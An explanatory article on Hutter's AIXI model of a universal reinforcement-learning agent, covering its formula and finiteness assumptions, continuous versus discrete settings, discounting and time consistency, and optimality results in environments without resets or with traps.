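# AIXI in a continuous world without episodes, and whether physical discreteness matters

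## What is AIXI, and where does it assume that things are discrete?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience how they behave, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by joining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its world, and Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction gives a way to predict a sequence when the probabilities are unknown. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for Solomonoff's probability distribution.

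No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mainly as a theoretical limit. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper bound on machine intelligence. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page textbook on the theory around it.

Hutter built AIXI out of discrete parts. At each numbered step, the agent picks an action from a list and receives one of a list of possible inputs. Physics is usually written with continuous time and continuous quantities, and a robot working in a house gets no signal that one round has ended and the next has begun. Whether this mismatch causes problems depends on which parts of the definition have to be discrete, and why.

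### The agent, the environment and the history

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models both as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on unlimited tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes its percepts on another. Each machine also has a private work tape. The environment does nothing while the agent computes, however long that takes, because cycles are the model's only unit of time.

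The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the current action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. Most algorithms for this kind of learning, called reinforcement learning, rely on a compact "state" that contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter doesn't assume that there is such a state, that the rules stay the same over time, or that the agent sees everything that matters. The complete history serves as the state, and because it grows in every cycle, no state repeats.

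Suppose first that the agent knows the environment's probabilities. It can then find its best action by working backwards from the last cycle, $m$. For every history that could precede cycle $m$, it calculates each action's average final reward over the possible percepts and keeps the action with the highest average. It then does the same for cycle $m-1$, adding to each reward the best average still obtainable afterwards, and so on back to the present. This is called expectimax, because it alternates between expectations (averages) over percepts and maxima over actions. In Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 only for winning a game would play very badly if it maximised just the next reward instead of looking further ahead.

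### The universal prior

When the agent does not know the environment, it can use Solomonoff's method, which considers every program that could be producing the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Simplicity is measured here by Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can output it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

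To get probabilities out of this, imagine a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips as its program. The universal prior $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the machine, $p$ ranges over programs, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. Every additional bit halves a program's weight.

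Solomonoff proved that predictions from $\xi$ converge on the truth whenever a program can calculate the true distribution, $\mu$. For a sequence of bits, the squared gap between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu$, averaged under $\mu$ and summed over all future steps, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, or about 0.35 for each bit of complexity in $\mu$. Because this sum is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero. Hutter extends the result to environments that respond to actions, but the convergence concerns only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes. It doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent never tries.

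### The formula

AIXI is what results when the universal prior replaces the known probabilities in expectimax. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the model into one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Here $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. This sum is therefore the prior weight of one complete course of events. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Each remaining $\sum$ adds over the percepts that could arrive in a cycle, and each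 $\max$ picks the best action given the percepts received by then. The two alternate because the agent sees the percept of cycle $k$ before it chooses the action of cycle $k+1$. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself instead of its value.

At cycle $k$, the sum includes only programs that would have output the percepts AIXI has received so far, given its past actions. AIXI learns only by eliminating the other programs. The remaining weights don't add up to 1, but rescaling them would multiply every action's expected value by the same factor, so the best action would stay the same.

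Each $q$ is deterministic, but the formula also covers noisy environments, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, also gives a version of the model in which probabilistic environments $\nu$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, replace the programs.

In a toy example, the agent considers only two programs: A, which is 2 bits long, and B, which is 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. There are two actions, left and right, and two cycles. The percept is just the reward. Going left gives a reward of 2 under either program, while going right gives 0 under A and 5 under B.

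If the agent goes left first, it receives 2 and learns nothing, since both programs print 2. In the second cycle right would bring an average of 5/3, so left is again the better choice, and the total comes to 4. If the agent goes right first, the reward reveals which program is running. With probability 2/3 the reward is 0, B drops out, and the agent goes left for a total of 2. With probability 1/3 the reward is 5, A drops out, and the agent goes right again for a total of 10. The average is

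$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10=\tfrac{14}{3}\approx 4.67,$$

which beats 4, and so the agent goes right. With a horizon of a single cycle it would have gone left, because 2 is more than 5/3. It would also have gone left if it had to fix both actions in advance, since the best fixed plan, left twice, yields only 4. The gain comes entirely from the second maximum sitting inside the first sum, where the agent can use what it has just learned. Genewein and colleagues make the general point: AIXI has no separate rule for exploring, and it explores whenever it expects the information to pay.

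### Hutter's finiteness assumption

In the toy case, every sum and maximum runs over two or three items, so every sum converges and every maximum exists. To keep this true in general, Hutter assumes that the sets of percepts and actions are finite, that rewards are non-negative and bounded, and that the horizon $m$ is finite. His stated purpose is to avoid "cumbersome convergence and existence considerations".

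Either finitely many percepts or bounded rewards are enough to ensure that a single average reward exists. Finitely many percepts carry finitely many rewards, so one reward is the largest, and bounded rewards have an average even when infinitely many percepts are possible. Hutter notes that some arguments need both conditions. If neither holds, an action could give a reward of $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Each possibility adds exactly 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and the agent cannot rank two such gambles by their averages.

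If the set of actions is finite, some action always attains the maximum. If there were an action for every positive whole number $n$, and action $n$ gave a reward of $1-1/n$, then each action would be worse than the next and $\arg\max$ would be empty.

An infinite future causes the same failure with only two actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which the agent receives a single reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the cycle in which it first takes action 1. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but never acting earns nothing, so there is no best policy. The paper attributes this to a lack of continuity. Continuity would require histories that agree for a very long time to have nearly equal value, but waiting forever is worth 0, while waiting for a million cycles and then acting is worth almost 1. A finite horizon removes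 the problem, as does a discount that shrinks later rewards fast enough. Hutter says he used a finite horizon $m$ mainly because the limit as $m$ goes to infinity might not exist. Rewards need to be non-negative only for AIXI$tl$, his version of the agent with limits on computing time and program length.

These conditions are sufficient for certain sums and maxima to exist, and are not claims about the world. Hutter adds that many of the theorems generalise when some or all of the conditions are dropped. For instance, a continuous range of actions still contains a best action if the range is closed and bounded and the value varies continuously along it.

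The finite sets he has in mind are also enormous. He imagines an agent that receives images from a digital video camera and draws images on a monitor, and he writes down typical sizes:

$$1 \ll 2^{16} \ll 2^{24} < 2^{32} \ll 2^{65536}$$

The action and percept of one cycle together take up about $2^{16}$ (65,536) bits, as much as a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The agent has typically been through $2^{24}$ cycles (about 17 million) of a lifetime of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion), which would last 136 years at one cycle a second. There are $2^{65536}$ possible action-percept pairs, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The agent therefore cannot try every action or meet every percept in its lifetime, and it cannot rely on seeing the same percept again.

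So AIXI learns by generalising through the programs that fit the whole history, not by looking up what happened the last time it was in exactly this situation. In this respect a continuum of percepts, where exact repetition is equally hopeless, would create no new difficulty. A large set of actions can cause difficulty, even if the set is finite. Hutter describes a class of environments in which exactly one of $N$ complicated actions earns a reward and all the others earn nothing. Whatever order an agent tries them in, some environment in the class makes it fail $N-1$ times before it succeeds. If $N$ is anywhere near $2^{65536}$, the agent will never succeed.

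Hutter has consistently been open to infinite sets. In 2003 he wrote that the natural numbers "would be ideal" as the set of possible actions and percepts, provided somebody first showed that the maxima exist. He also listed continuous model classes, infinite action and percept sets, and an infinite lifetime as topics that might be worth studying, though they were not needed in practice. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) states that countably infinite sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, would be rich enough for every problem, and that even two symbols suffice if the agent receives and sends complicated messages one bit at a time.

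When percepts are sent one bit per cycle, a 65,536-bit image takes 65,536 cycles to arrive, and an agent that used to plan ten images ahead has to plan 655,360 cycles ahead. Finer percepts therefore take more cycles. A real number with infinitely many digits never arrives in full, but after enough cycles the digits received specify it more precisely than any instrument could measure it.

Later accounts do not treat finiteness as any more central to AIXI. In 2012 Hutter wrote that any finite action and percept sets, together with a reasonable universal machine and a large finite lifetime, completely determine AIXI's behaviour. Aslanides allows countable sets, says this restriction is for simplicity, and adds that many but not all of the important results carry over to continuous spaces. Genewein and colleagues' list of core assumptions includes a computable environment, the universal prior,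 and a horizon or discount, but not finite sets.

### Four things that can be discrete or continuous

"Discrete" can apply to the percepts, the actions, time, or the state of the world, and AIXI treats these four quite differently. Some can be discrete while others are continuous. For example, the temperature of a room with a thermostat is continuous and changes in continuous time, but the sensor may report it to the nearest tenth of a degree, once a minute, and the heater may have only two settings.

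| | What the definition requires | Where it enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts | A finite set; countable sets also work if rewards are bounded | Each sum over $o$ and $r$ |
| Actions | A finite set, or at least one in which a best action always exists | Each maximum over $a$ |
| Time | Numbered cycles in which agent and environment take turns | The indices $k$ to $m$ |
| State of the world | Nothing, as long as the percepts follow a computable distribution | The programs $q$ |

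The formula has no symbol for the state of the world. A program $q$ may store other information on its work tape, but only the percepts it prints affect the agent's choice. AIXI treats two worlds as the same environment if they give the same probabilities for every percept after every history, even if their inner workings differ. The state of the world can therefore be continuous, as long as it is computable.

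A distribution is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. The program takes a history, an action and a tolerance, such as one part in a million, then returns the probability of each next percept to within that tolerance and halts. The distribution for the room with the thermostat can be computable even though the temperature varies continuously. If the room loses heat according to a simple law and the sensor has bell-shaped noise, the probability of a reading of 20.3 degrees is the area under a bell curve between 20.25 and 20.35. A program can calculate that area to any precision, provided it can also calculate the constants in the law, such as the rate of heat loss.

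Discreteness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a world to be in AIXI's class of environments. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, and an environment shows a 1 in cycle $k$ if program $k$ eventually halts and a 0 if it runs forever. This environment is discrete, since its percepts are single bits and its time comes in steps. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can produce this sequence of bits, so the environment is outside AIXI's class.

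Strictly, AIXI averages over a slightly wider class than the computable environments. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* requires only that the environments in this class be lower semicomputable. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value from below, without ever indicating how far away it is. The universal prior is lower semicomputable, because one can run all programs side by side and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ prints the string $x$. The total rises towards $\xi(x)$, but a program that is still running may add to it later, and no general method can tell whether it will. This is one source of AIXI's incomputability. Every computable environment is also lower semicomputable, and *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes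 the wider class as the largest class of models that a Turing machine can express.

Whether the actual world belongs to AIXI's class of environments is an empirical question that mathematics cannot settle. Hutter thought that the world relevant to humans "seems mainly to be computable" but did not elaborate. Genewein and colleagues write that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, then the class contains every environment that could physically exist. They call the premise a widely accepted conjecture, but note that the physicist Roger Penrose dissents because he thinks understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate.

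## Does AIXI need its life divided into episodes?

AIXI does not need episodes. Many reinforcement-learning systems train in them. When a game ends or a simulated robot falls over, the simulator puts everything back to the start. This reset lets the system try the same situation again and marks where the score for one try is complete. AIXI never relies on a second try, because it learns by eliminating the programs that don't fit its history. But it still has to stop adding up future rewards somewhere, and without the end of an episode, its designer has to choose where.

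Algorithms that learn from repeated tries usually assume the Markov property, which means that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and the current action. The property fails for a house robot once it puts a cup in a cupboard and closes the door, because its camera image no longer shows where the cup is. AIXI doesn't need the Markov property because it uses the full history as its state, and that history includes where the cup went. It also doesn't need stationarity, the assumption that the environment's rules never change. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that, in the general case, no summary of the past simpler than the full history is sufficient.

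### Independent episodes as a special case

Episodes still have a place in the theory. Hutter calls an environment factorizable if its cycles fall into groups that are statistically independent of one another. Suppose episode $i$ runs from cycle $n_i+1$ to cycle $n_{i+1}$, and write $x_k$ for the percept $o_kr_k$. The probability of all the percepts is then a product with one factor for each episode:

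$$\mu(x_1\ldots x_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)=\prod_{i=0}^{s-1}\mu_i\big(x_{n_i+1}\ldots x_{n_{i+1}}\mid a_{n_i+1}\ldots a_{n_{i+1}}\big)$$

Each factor $\mu_i$ involves only the actions and percepts of its own episode, so nothing the agent does in one episode affects another.

In such an environment, a horizon longer than the longest episode makes no difference to an agent that knows $\mu$. The agent's expected future reward is the sum of what it can still get in the current episode and what it can get in later ones. Its current action doesn't affect the later part, so that part adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't change which is best. If no episode has more than $l$ cycles, a horizon of $l$ always reaches the end of the current one. The agent would therefore choose the same action with any horizon of at least $l$, and letting the horizon go to infinity causes no problem.

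Hutter's chess-playing agent faces an environment of this kind if it plays one game after another, making one move per cycle. Suppose every game takes exactly 200 cycles, with dummy moves filling the time after an early checkmate. The agent then plays the same way whether its horizon is 200 cycles or 2 million. Without the dummy moves, a new game starts as soon as the old one ends, and a far-sighted agent also tries to win quickly, because it can then play more games in its lifetime. The games are no longer strictly independent, since the moves in one affect when the next begins, but Hutter considers this dependence slight.

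All this assumes that the agent knows $\mu$, which AIXI does not. In the toy example with programs A and B, the reward depended only on the current action, so each cycle was a separate episode. An agent that knew the program would have needed a horizon of only one cycle, but the agent that didn't know it needed two, because it could use in the second cycle what it learned in the first. Similarly, the only informative reward in a chess game comes at the end, so the agent can use what it learns from that reward only in later games. The horizon therefore still matters for AIXI while it is learning, even if the episodes are independent.

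### Choosing how far to look ahead

A discount gives the reward in cycle $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, and the agent maximises the weighted sum. If rewards are bounded and the weights from cycle $k$ onwards have a finite sum $\Gamma_k=\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\cdots$, the value of an infinite future is finite. Discounts can be compared by their effective horizon, which *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines as the number of cycles it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half of $\Gamma_k$.

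With a fixed lifetime, rewards up to cycle $m$ have a weight of 1 and later rewards have a weight of 0. This is the right choice if $m$ is known in advance, but it usually isn't, since people often decide how long to run a system based on how well it is doing.

Geometric discounting sets $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, half of the weight lies in the next 69 cycles and 63% in the next 100, so the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ cycles ahead. This makes sense for an agent that has a 1% chance of dying in each cycle. Without such a reason, the 100 cycles are as arbitrary as a fixed lifetime, and some tasks will need a longer horizon. Hutter remarks that an effective horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Geometric discounting is nevertheless the most common choice. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses it for a universal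 agent that predicts its own future reward directly, and notes that some other discounts would complicate the analysis by allowing infinitely many possible reward totals.

Under power-law discounting, the weights fall as a power of the cycle number. The easiest case to calculate is $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$. Neighbouring terms cancel, so the weights from cycle $k$ onward sum to $\Gamma_k=1/k$, which halves by cycle $2k$. The effective horizon is therefore exactly $k$, so an agent in its hundredth cycle looks 100 cycles ahead. Hutter compares this to people, who at the age of $k$ years rarely plan for more than the next $k$. This discounting has no fixed time scale, but the designer still picks the exponent. With weights of $k^{-1.5}$ the effective horizon is about $3k$, and with $k^{-1.1}$ it is about $1{,}023k$. The agent also needs a definite first cycle from which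 to count its age.

The universal discount, $\gamma_k=2^{-K(k)}$, gives more weight to cycles whose numbers have low Kolmogorov complexity, so its weights don't fall steadily. A short program can output $2^{1000}$, while most numbers just below it need a program of nearly 1,000 bits, so a reward in cycle $2^{1000}$ counts for far more than a reward in most of the cycles shortly before. Because some enormous numbers have very short programs, the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. In 2003 Hutter preferred this discount, arguing that an environment can reproduce the effect of a more short-sighted discount by making its rewards shrink over time. However, the weights are incomputable, so they don't meet the assumptions Leike makes to keep discounted sums computable.

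| Discount | Weight of the reward in cycle $k$ | Effective horizon in cycle $k$ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle $m$, then 0 | Half of the remaining cycles | Somebody knows $m$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | Constant: 69 cycles if $\gamma=0.99$ | One time scale suits every task |
| Power law | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k$ | Planning should lengthen in proportion to age |
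| Universal | $2^{-K(k)}$ | Grows faster than any computable function | Incomputable weights are acceptable |

### Average reward and the immortal agent

If the agent lives forever, using average reward per cycle avoids having to choose a lifetime or a discount, but the long-run average is unaffected by any finite stretch of bad behaviour. Suppose an agent earns nothing for a million cycles and then a reward of 1 in every cycle. After a billion cycles its average is 0.999, and in the limit it is 1, the same as if it had earned 1 from the start. The agent therefore has no reason to start now instead of a million cycles later, and the same is true once those cycles have passed.

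The average may also fail to converge. If rewards of 1 and 0 come in runs that keep doubling in length (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s), the average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. However, Hutter proved that for any discount whose weights never increase, the long-run discounted value equals the long-run average reward if both converge. Average reward can therefore measure how well a discounting agent does in the long run, though it is a poor guide to the next action.

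Summing all rewards and letting the lifetime grow without limit leads to a worse failure. In an example from Hutter, an agent that works for $s$ consecutive days may then take $s^2$ days of holiday. Each working day gives a reward of 0, and each day of earned holiday gives 1. Because the holiday grows with the square of the work, one long stretch of work is better than several short ones. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ days therefore works for $s$ days and rests for $s^2$, where $s+s^2=m$. If $m$ is 110, it works for 10 days and gets a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only 72.

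With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent works for 100 days before its first holiday, and with a lifetime of 1,001,000 days it works for 1,000. As the lifetime grows, the holiday starts later and later, without limit. An agent with an infinite lifetime always calculates that it would do better to work one more day, so it never takes a holiday and earns nothing.

The agent's behaviour is well defined here. When the set of actions is finite, at least one action is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes, and Hutter has the immortal agent take that action. Good plans also exist, such as alternating 100 days of work with 10,000 days off, which would bring a reward on 99% of days forever. But the best plans for longer and longer lifetimes converge on a worthless plan, as in the earlier case of the reward that grew with waiting. A discount prevents this. Among schedules of $s$ days of work followed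 by $s^2$ days off, an agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.99 does best with 11 days of work and 121 days off.

An agent that knows the rule fails in the same way, so ignorance isn't the cause either. Hutter expects that AIXI would discover the rule after some trial and error and then probably work forever too. The environment is unusual because a reward can depend on work done arbitrarily long ago, which is the opposite of independent episodes. Hutter conjectured that an infinite horizon does no harm in environments where distant cycles are only loosely connected, but he had no proof.

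### Keeping to a plan

Another way to avoid choosing a lifetime is to look a constant number of cycles ahead, as many game-playing programs do. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example where this fails. An agent can stop in any cycle $t$ and collect a single reward of $t/(t+1)$. Suppose it considers only the current cycle and the next. In cycle 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 in the next cycle, so it waits. In cycle 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 in the next, so it waits again. In every cycle it plans to stop in the next one, and it never collects a reward. A geometric agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would stop in cycle 9 or 10, which it values equally because $0.99\cdot\frac{10}{11}=\frac{9}{10}$.

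Lattimore and Hutter call a discount time consistent if the agent never changes its plan merely because time has passed. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward in cycle $t$. They prove that a discount is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\quad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

In other words, the remaining weights may all be rescaled together as the agent ages, but their proportions must not change. Rescaling is harmless because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same factor. If the proportions did change, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward in one cycle and a slightly larger one in a later cycle, with the sizes set so that it prefers one at first and the other when the time comes.

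Many people behave like this with money. They prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would take \$100 at once over \$110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, with weights of $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, reproduces this reversal. With $\kappa=1$, the weights of cycles 30 and 31 seen from cycle 1 are 1/30 and 1/31, a difference of about 3%, so the \$110 is worth more. Seen from cycle 30, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the \$100 is worth more.

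The hyperbolic agent changes its mind because it measures delays from the present. Robert Strotz, an economist, showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent discount among those that depend only on the delay. The power-law discount avoids the problem by weighting each cycle according to the agent's age at that cycle, so the weights $1/(30\cdot31)$ and $1/(31\cdot32)$ for cycles 30 and 31 are the same in cycle 1 as in cycle 30. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but it planned to do so from the start. A fixed lifetime is also time consistent.

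*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests several discount functions on an agent that knows its environment and plans by approximate search. In each of 200 cycles, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 that required six cycles of effort. Agents with geometric discounting collected a total of 33,000 if their discount factor was 0.6 or more, and 792 if it was 0.4 or less. A hyperbolic agent with $\kappa=1.8$ planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one, so it always took the small reward and also collected 792. A power-law agent with weights of $t^{-1.01}$ took small rewards for about 100 cycles, gradually switched to the large ones, and collected 15,412 without departing from its plans.

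Lamont and colleagues read these results as agreeing with the theory, but their published settings don't fully explain them. For the hyperbolic agent, a reward five cycles away has a weight of 1/10, so the large reward is worth 100, against less than 8 for the six small rewards it would replace. An exact planner would have pursued the large reward immediately, so the delay must come from the approximate search or some other detail of the program. A similar calculation suggests that the settings may not fully explain why the power-law agent starts out short-sighted either.

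Small inconsistencies cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the sum of the changes in the weights from one cycle to the next, so rounding errors in a geometric discount are harmless. An agent that knows it is inconsistent can also treat its future selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would want to abandon. At least one such plan always exists, but there may be several, and the theory gives no general way to choose between them. The stopping example has two, which earn 1/2 and 2/3.

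### What remains arbitrary

Time consistency rules out a sliding horizon of constant length, but a designer can still choose almost any weights for cycles 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as the agent keeps to them. In 2003 Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI, and by 2006 his preference had moved from the universal discount to a quadratic one.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought that any sufficiently large and simple horizon might do, and suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles. In the holiday example, an agent with that horizon would work for about $2^{32768}$ days before its first day off, but Hutter had in mind a lifetime of only $2^{32}$ cycles, so the agent would never reach it. In such an environment, a horizon far longer than the agent's real lifetime is as bad as an infinite one.

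Another proposal, which Lattimore and Hutter discuss, is to drop the discount and let the environment's own rewards express any preference for earlier or later rewards. The total then stays finite only if the theory excludes environments whose expected rewards don't shrink quickly enough, so the designer has to restrict the class of environments instead of choosing a discount. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the reward sum with any continuous utility function over whole histories. A discounted sum is one example, so the designer has even more functions to choose from. Even a geometric discount factor of 0.99 per cycle doesn't fix how far ahead the agent looks in real time, because 100 cycles could last 100 milliseconds or 100 days.

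## What can be guaranteed when nothing is ever reset?

Without resets, an agent can lose all future reward through one mistake. Hutter illustrates this with two environments that each have two actions, 0 and 1. In environment $\mu_0$, taking action 0 in the first cycle leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and taking action 1 leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. In environment $\mu_1$, the outcomes are reversed. Later actions have no effect, so hell is a trap that the agent can never leave.

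No agent can do well in both environments. An agent has received no percepts before its first action, so it must choose that action in the same way in both. Suppose its first action is 1 with probability $p$ and it lives for $m$ cycles. Its expected total reward is then $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_0$. These add up to $m$, so at least one is no more than $m/2$, although an agent that knew its environment would collect $m$ in either. An agent that doesn't randomise collects nothing in one of the two.

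Resets would make the problem easy. If the environment returned to its starting point every 100 cycles, an agent that remembered its first try would choose wrongly at most once and so lose at most 100 units of reward, however long it ran. The difficulty doesn't depend on continuity, since the example has only two actions and two rewards.

A guarantee for an agent that is never reset must therefore either apply only to environments without traps or leave out the damage that traps do. Self-optimisation requires the agent's average reward since the first cycle to approach the best achievable average, so an agent that falls into hell fails. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy only from its current situation onwards. An agent in hell meets this standard trivially, because no policy could earn any reward there.

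### Environments without traps

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter considered any countable class of environments, with a positive weight $w_\nu$ for each environment $\nu$. The Bayesian agent for this class maximises expected reward under the weighted mixture, as AIXI does under the universal prior. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in every environment of the class, then the Bayesian agent is too.

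The proof takes one line. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the best expected total reward in $\nu$, $V^\xi_\nu$ what the Bayesian agent gets there, and $V^{\tilde p}_\nu$ what the self-optimising policy gets. If $\mu$ is the true environment, then

$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu-V^\xi_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^\xi_\nu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde p}_\nu).$$

The first step holds because no term of the sum is negative. The second holds because the Bayesian agent maximises the weighted sum of values, so no other policy has a smaller weighted shortfall. After division by the lifetime $m$, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, so the left-hand side must too. The weight $w_\mu$ affects how soon this happens. If the weighted shortfall of the other policy is 0.0001 per cycle and the true environment has a weight of 1/1,000, the proof guarantees only that the Bayesian agent falls short by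 at most 0.1 per cycle.

The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI itself, because AIXI's class contains both heaven-and-hell environments, so no policy is self-optimising across the whole class. Each narrower class has its own Bayesian agent, and the designer has to know in advance that the true environment belongs to that class.

Hutter lists several classes of environment that do have self-optimising policies, including bandits (slot machines with unknown payout rates), prediction and classification tasks, repeated games, environments with independent episodes, and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, so the latest percept serves as the state. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Many authors use a stronger condition that requires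 this of every policy. A building is ergodic if a robot can always get back to any room, but not if it has a shaft that the robot can fall into and never leave.

Hutter shows that a self-optimising policy exists for ergodic processes by describing an agent that acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ cycles, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. If $m$ is a million, the agent explores for 10,000 cycles, or 1% of its lifetime, and its estimates have errors of around $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, also 1%. The shortfall in reward per cycle therefore shrinks as $m^{-1/3}$, times a constant that depends on the environment.

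That constant can be very large. For a process with ten states and two actions, where every possible transition has probability at least 1/2, Hutter's bound guarantees one expected observation of each possible transition only after about 10 million cycles of random actions. This is a worst-case figure for crude exploration, but it shows that the theorem guarantees little within a realistic lifetime.

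The theorem covers only countable classes, but there are uncountably many ergodic processes because transition probabilities are real numbers. Hutter suggests using the processes with rational or computable probabilities, which come arbitrarily close to all the others. He adds that most of the results carry over to continuously parameterised classes under mild conditions.

With discounting, the result for ergodic processes needs an effective horizon that grows without limit. Suppose an agent needs 50 cycles to explore. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.99, the next 50 cycles always carry 39% of the remaining weight, so exploration takes up the same large share however long the agent has been running. With the power-law weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the next 50 cycles carry only 0.5% of the remaining weight at cycle 10,000, and the share keeps falling.

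### Why AIXI stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement because past losses don't count. From here on, the value of a policy is the discounted average of its expected future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best possible value and the policy's value goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far goes to zero.

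Hutter proposed a standard of this kind in 2003. It counts the cycles in which AIXI chooses differently from an agent that knows the environment and has the same history. In the heaven-and-hell example, the wrong first action counts as one error instead of $m$ lost rewards. He claimed that the proportion of errors would go to zero for every environment "of relevance", though he left open whether some strange environments were exceptions.

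Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent is asymptotically optimal if its class includes all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* restates the proof using two actions, "stay" and "explore". In environment $\mu$, staying earns 1/2 in every cycle. Exploring in cycle $t$ sends the agent down a corridor where it earns nothing until all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is used up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor lasts 688 cycles if the agent enters it in cycle 1,000 and 1,375 cycles if it enters in cycle 1,000,000.

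Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Each time it entered the corridor in cycle $t$, its policy would be worth at most $1/t$. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so this estimate would approach zero. But $\mu$ is deterministic and fits everything the agent has seen, so its weight never drops below the prior weight $w_\mu$. The agent could earn 1/2 in $\mu$ by staying, so it must value its best policy at no less than $w_\mu/2$. This is a contradiction, so after some cycle $t_0$ the agent never explores again.

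Another environment behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent receives the same percepts as in $\mu$ and keeps choosing to stay, so it earns 1/2 when it could earn 1. The gap is 1/2 in every later cycle, so the agent fails both the weak and strong standards. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

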